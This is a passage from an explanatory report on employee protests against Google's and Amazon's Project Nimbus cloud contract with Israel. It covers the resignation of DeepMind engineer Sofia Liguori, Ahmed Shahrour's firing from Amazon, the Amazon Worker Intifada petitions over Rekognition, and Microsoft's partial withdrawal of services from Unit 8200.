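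Google rejected the DeepMind UK staff's request for union recognition but offered to meet the unions through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Even if the staff won statutory recognition, it would give a union the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and they would still have to persuade Google to discuss its customers.

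Sofia Liguori, one of the 600 signers, had worked at DeepMind since 2023 on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused, Breese reported. Liguori said that when she shared news articles in internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide." She stopped working when Google signed the Pentagon agreement, used up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned on October 20, 2026.

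Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to Google's current contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Other researchers had recently left AI companies over fears of what the technology might do in future. She also told Ette Media, in *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), that the consultancy Google hired to vet Nimbus had recommended writing the AI Principles into the contract. The accounts of her resignation describe her as active among DeepMind's staff but don't connect her with No Tech for Apartheid.

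Liguori's employment contract banned her for life from criticizing the company, and she broke that ban by speaking out. Colleagues in Google's AI division checked their own contracts, found similar clauses and complained. In early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the ban against people who had left, but this assurance did not cover current employees.

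## Protests and dismissals at Amazon

No Tech for Apartheid was protesting against Amazon well before the April 2024 firings at Google. It usually targeted the AWS Summit, a customer conference that AWS holds in several cities each year.

### Interruptions at the AWS Summit

On July 26, 2023, five people interrupted a keynote by Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president responsible for databases and machine learning, at Amazon's New York summit. The campaign's own press release, MPower Change's *Amazon Labor Union Joins Amazon Tech Workers To Protest Amazon's Cloud Contracts*, and a report from an outlet hostile to the protest, JNS's *Anti-Israel protesters disrupt keynote speech at Amazon summit*, both give that number. Neither identifies the five, so it is unclear whether any of them worked at Amazon.

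Amazon employees did protest openly that day. Two software engineers of Palestinian descent, Alestin Sphere and Laith Abad, criticized the contract under their own names in the press release. Abad said he wanted "a real say in my labor." Co-founders of the Amazon Labor Union, a warehouse workers' union, joined the crowd outside. MPower Change called it the first joint collective action by Amazon's warehouse and tech workers. In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, more than 1,700 Amazon employees petitioned chief executive Andy Jassy to cancel all contracts with the Israeli military and call for a ceasefire, according to Arab News' *Amazon suspends Palestinian employee over protest against Israeli ties*.

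The next interruption came at the Washington summit in June 2024, two months after Google's firings. Dave Levy, who oversees AWS's sales to the public sector, had just begun to speak when several audience members in turn accused Amazon of complicity in genocide. Bloomberg (2024) reported that they were escorted out, and No Tech for Apartheid later posted videos. Levy was a relevant target because Nimbus is a public-sector contract. Amazon's statement did not mention the contract and said that AWS makes its technology available to all customers, "wherever they are located."

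Amazon was better prepared in New York on July 10. It let only approved people into the keynote by Matt Wood, its vice president for AI products. The activists had registered online, but all of them received emails saying there was too little space, according to *Amazon Ramps Up Security to Head Off Project Nimbus Protests* (Haskins, 2024). They went to the conference anyway. Security confiscated their posters and flyers during bag checks that not every attendee had to go through, and they did not manage to interrupt Wood as planned. Five other organizers held banners and handed out flyers outside, behind barricades.

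An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss the security measures and said the company was "pleased" to have hosted people in the hall, in overflow rooms and online. The hall may have been full, but a shortage of seats doesn't explain the selective bag checks and is unlikely to have kept out all of the activists by chance.

Five people had planned to interrupt Wood. Two of them, Zelda Montes and Hasan Ibraheem, were software engineers whom Google had fired in April. Jamie Kowalski had worked on software at Amazon for six years before leaving. A fourth had recently lost a job at Meta after raising concerns about anti-Palestinian censorship, and the fifth was a tech worker who did not give a name.

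Amazon therefore could not fire at least four of the five, though they still risked arrest, as Ibraheem had found at Google, and perhaps the loss of future job offers. A current employee who joined in would have risked being fired, as the Google workers had been. Those dismissals had given the campaign a small group of experienced people who could protest at any company. But Montes and Ibraheem were publicly known by then, so their names would have been easy to spot on a registration list.

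Current Amazon employees remained in the campaign. On December 21, 2024, No Tech For Apartheid (2024) issued a statement from its Amazon tech workers supporting strikes at the company's warehouses. The workers asked colleagues to give to the strike fund and promised to join the picket line on Staten Island. This continued the 2023 alliance, but no engineer signed the statement by name, though Sphere and Abad might have done so before the firings.

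### The dismissal of Ahmed Shahrour

In September 2025 Ahmed Shahrour, a 29-year-old Palestinian software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, risked protesting under his own name. He built internal tools for Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain. Shortly after 8 a.m. on September 8, he posted a long message against Project Nimbus across the company's Slack channels and emailed it to Jassy and other executives. Arab News reported that Amazon cut off his access to its systems two hours later and suspended him with pay.

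Of Interest published the full text under the headline *Amazon fires engineer after internal message critical of company's work*, though Shahrour had been suspended rather than fired. He wrote that he had nearly resigned, but a colleague persuaded him that he could do more by staying and organizing. He said employees had already tried the proper channels, but Amazon had ignored the 2023 petition and a 2024 shareholder proposal for an independent investigation of AWS customers had failed.

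He also accused Amazon of a double standard. He wrote that colleagues had insulted Palestinians on Slack without being punished, while Amazon gave a written warning to a Palestinian employee who had shared a CNN story on US doctors volunteering in Gaza. Amazon's public statements on the case did not address these examples.

One of the central claims in Shahrour's letter was that Nimbus powers Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly uses to generate targets. But Haskins had found it unclear whether Lavender had any connection to Nimbus.

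While suspended, Shahrour handed out flyers outside Amazon's Seattle offices. When he entered a lobby, security warned him that he was trespassing and that they would call the police if he stayed, according to GeekWire. Amazon fired him by email on October 13, after five weeks. Krieg, in *Amazon Fires Palestinian Worker For Speaking Out Against Company's Participation In Genocide*, gave the fullest account of the company's three grounds:

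- He had breached the standards of conduct with statements intended to "threaten, intimidate, coerce, or interfere with" leaders and colleagues.
- He had misused company resources by posting about the conflict in more than 300 Slack channels during working hours.
- He had broken the written communication policy, which tells staff to avoid "contentious matters" and use good judgment.

According to Palmer, in *Amazon fires employee for protesting company's work with Israel*, Shahrour called the dismissal "a blatant act of retaliation" meant to silence Palestinian voices and shield Amazon's work for Israel from scrutiny. He said the conduct rule would require workers to keep quiet for the sake of harmony, and that it was hypocritical to treat genocide as merely contentious. On the number of channels, Krieg, who openly sided with Shahrour, drew on an earlier interview with him to argue that many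 were social or affinity groups where people chat about other things all day.

Amazon's second ground is its strongest. Few employers would tolerate an employee posting the same message in 300 channels, whatever its subject, and Shahrour does not seem to have disputed the number. The charge of intimidation is weaker. The letter to executives did include the line "We will force your hand," but the means it proposed were organizing and handing out flyers. The name Shahrour gave his new group, Amazon Worker Intifada, may have alarmed some colleagues. Intifada is Arabic for uprising, and Palestinian uprisings have included both mass violence and civil disobedience. Amazon has not said publicly that the name played a part.

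Amazon insisted that it had acted on his conduct, not his politics, according to Calcalist's *Amazon fires worker over rule violations amid Gaza protest*. A ban on "contentious matters" makes that distinction hard to maintain, because someone has to decide which subjects are contentious. Krieg also reported that Amazon, in its email, treated his stand against Nimbus as a violation but not his concerns about the suppression of pro-Palestinian workers. Amazon may have been legally cautious, because US labor law protects complaints about working conditions.

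Shahrour seems to have acted apart from No Tech for Apartheid. His letter announced "a new, worker-led Palestinian resistance" and did not direct readers to the existing campaign. The press release about his suspension came through No Azure for Apartheid, which campaigns against Microsoft's work for Israel. He had already joined its protests. In August 2025, police arrested him and six other current and former tech workers after they occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to NDTV's *Amazon Fires Employee Who Protested Companys Ties to Israel*. No Tech for Apartheid does not seem to have issued a statement on his case. Both groups wanted Amazon to drop Nimbus, but the organizers who helped him came from the Microsoft campaign in his own city.

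### Amazon Worker Intifada

A week after Amazon fired Shahrour, the new group, Amazon Worker Intifada, published the petition *Amazon: End your Collaboration in Genocide* (2025), which described him as a member. The petition called on Amazon to end Nimbus and all other business with the Israeli government and arms makers, disclose its ties to Israel, protect pro-Palestinian speech at work, and reinstate Shahrour with an apology.

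The petition argued that Amazon was breaking its own rules, since AWS's Responsible AI Policy forbids customers to use its AI for unlawful tracking and identification. Under the leaked terms of Nimbus, however, Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of its services even when that use violates company policy, so the argument is weaker than it would be with most other customers.

A Guardian report on November 16, 2026, gave the group a more specific complaint. Citing leaked documents and military sources, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv in early 2024 to analyze them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. Soldiers photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, and the military used Rekognition to compare the pictures with its databases and flag suspected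 militants, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military also used it to look for hostages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

AWS told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. It also denied that Israeli soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers visit for routine meetings. The military declined to comment on its contracts. But the documents indicate that the military had told Amazon what the photographs were for, as Akram-Boshar (2026) emphasized in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*. AWS could have known the purpose of this upload even if it can't see inside a customer's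 account.

Truzman (2026), writing for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, objected in *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* that the Guardian never told readers what Rekognition can and cannot do. The tool's limits are relevant to how reliable the matches were, but not to whether the military told Amazon about the project.

Within days, Amazon Worker Intifada launched two petitions, one for employees and one for the public. Both called on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to Israel, to investigate how customers including Israel and ICE use Rekognition, and to promise not to punish workers who discuss the matter. By November 20, the employee petition had 248 signatures and the public one had 548, according to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026). Amazon is not known to have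 answered the petitions, and its reported comments responded to the Guardian's findings.

Shahrour, by then an organizer for the group, told Saunders that Amazon had done nothing about three earlier employee petitions, which drew 500 and 300 signatures in 2021 and 1,700 in 2023. He said the difference now was that "we're organized." The early signature count doesn't yet show better organization, though the new employee petition had been open for only a few days. The Google workers' petition on ICE had passed 800 signatures in two days.

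He had a precedent for the narrower demand. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. This shows that Amazon can withdraw the product from a whole class of customers, but it was under far more pressure in 2020. There were mass protests across the United States, and Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020) noted that IBM had announced its own retreat from facial recognition two days earlier. American police departments also had no contract like Nimbus.

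### The interruption in Geneva

Some of the people using the campaign's name had no known connection to Amazon's workforce. On July 8, 2026, activists took the stage during a speech by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference in Geneva. Two of them held a "No Tech for Apartheid" sign while others in the audience chanted "Drop Project Nimbus!" Vogels stepped off the stage. Security removed the sign-holders and then a man who had been addressing Vogels directly. As they took him out, the man asked why they were putting him in a chokehold.

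Common Dreams linked the activists to the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement, an international campaign for economic pressure on Israel, but did not say that the coalition of tech workers had organized the protest. People who had never worked for either company could now use the slogan without risking a job there, though they had less claim to inside knowledge. The man on stage told Vogels that Nimbus "develops Lavender," a stronger version of the claim Shahrour had made without public proof.

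### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

Activists at Amazon often cite Microsoft as evidence that a cloud company will give in to pressure. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit that had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Amazon Worker Intifada said No Azure for Apartheid had "successfully forced" Microsoft to act.

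Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr, who helped start the group while working there, in October 2024, the day after he organized a vigil for Gaza on its campus, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. The company fired two more employees who disrupted its 50th anniversary event in April 2025 and another four in August, according to Arab News. Police arrested 20 people at a protest on the company's campus on August 20, six days before the sit-in in Smith's office.

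The order of events suggests that the press influenced the final decision more than the protests did. In May 2025, after months of protest, Microsoft said that a review had found no evidence that Israel used its cloud to target people in Gaza. The Guardian's report on the phone calls appeared in August, and Microsoft then opened a new, independent review, according to The Denver Gazette's *Amazon suspends employee who protested contract with Israel* (2025). The cut-off came about five weeks later. The protests probably made the report harder to ignore, but they had not led to a cut-off before it appeared.

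The concession was also small. Scott Sutfin-Glowski, a Microsoft engineer who resigned that October after 13 years, wrote to colleagues that the vast majority of the Israeli military's subscriptions, which numbered at least 635, were still active, Palmer reported. Amazon Worker Intifada claimed that Israel transferred the phone recordings to AWS, though it named no source. If that is right, the pressure on Microsoft sent the business to Amazon, which had promised not to refuse it.

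Amazon and Google would find even a partial withdrawal harder than Microsoft did. Microsoft had said that storing surveillance data in this way would violate its terms of service, so it could present the cut-off as enforcing its ordinary rules. Amazon and Google cannot use that justification under the Nimbus terms. They could still breach the contract and pay the penalties, but a news report like the one that prompted Microsoft to act would have to embarrass them enough to make that worthwhile. The November 2026 report on Rekognition is the nearest equivalent so far at Amazon.

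Amazon could grant an investigation more easily than a ban on sales. The reported clauses penalize a company for restricting Israel's use of the cloud, and investigating that use would not restrict it. Amazon could at least establish what its own staff knew about the 3.5 million photographs without looking inside the customer's account.
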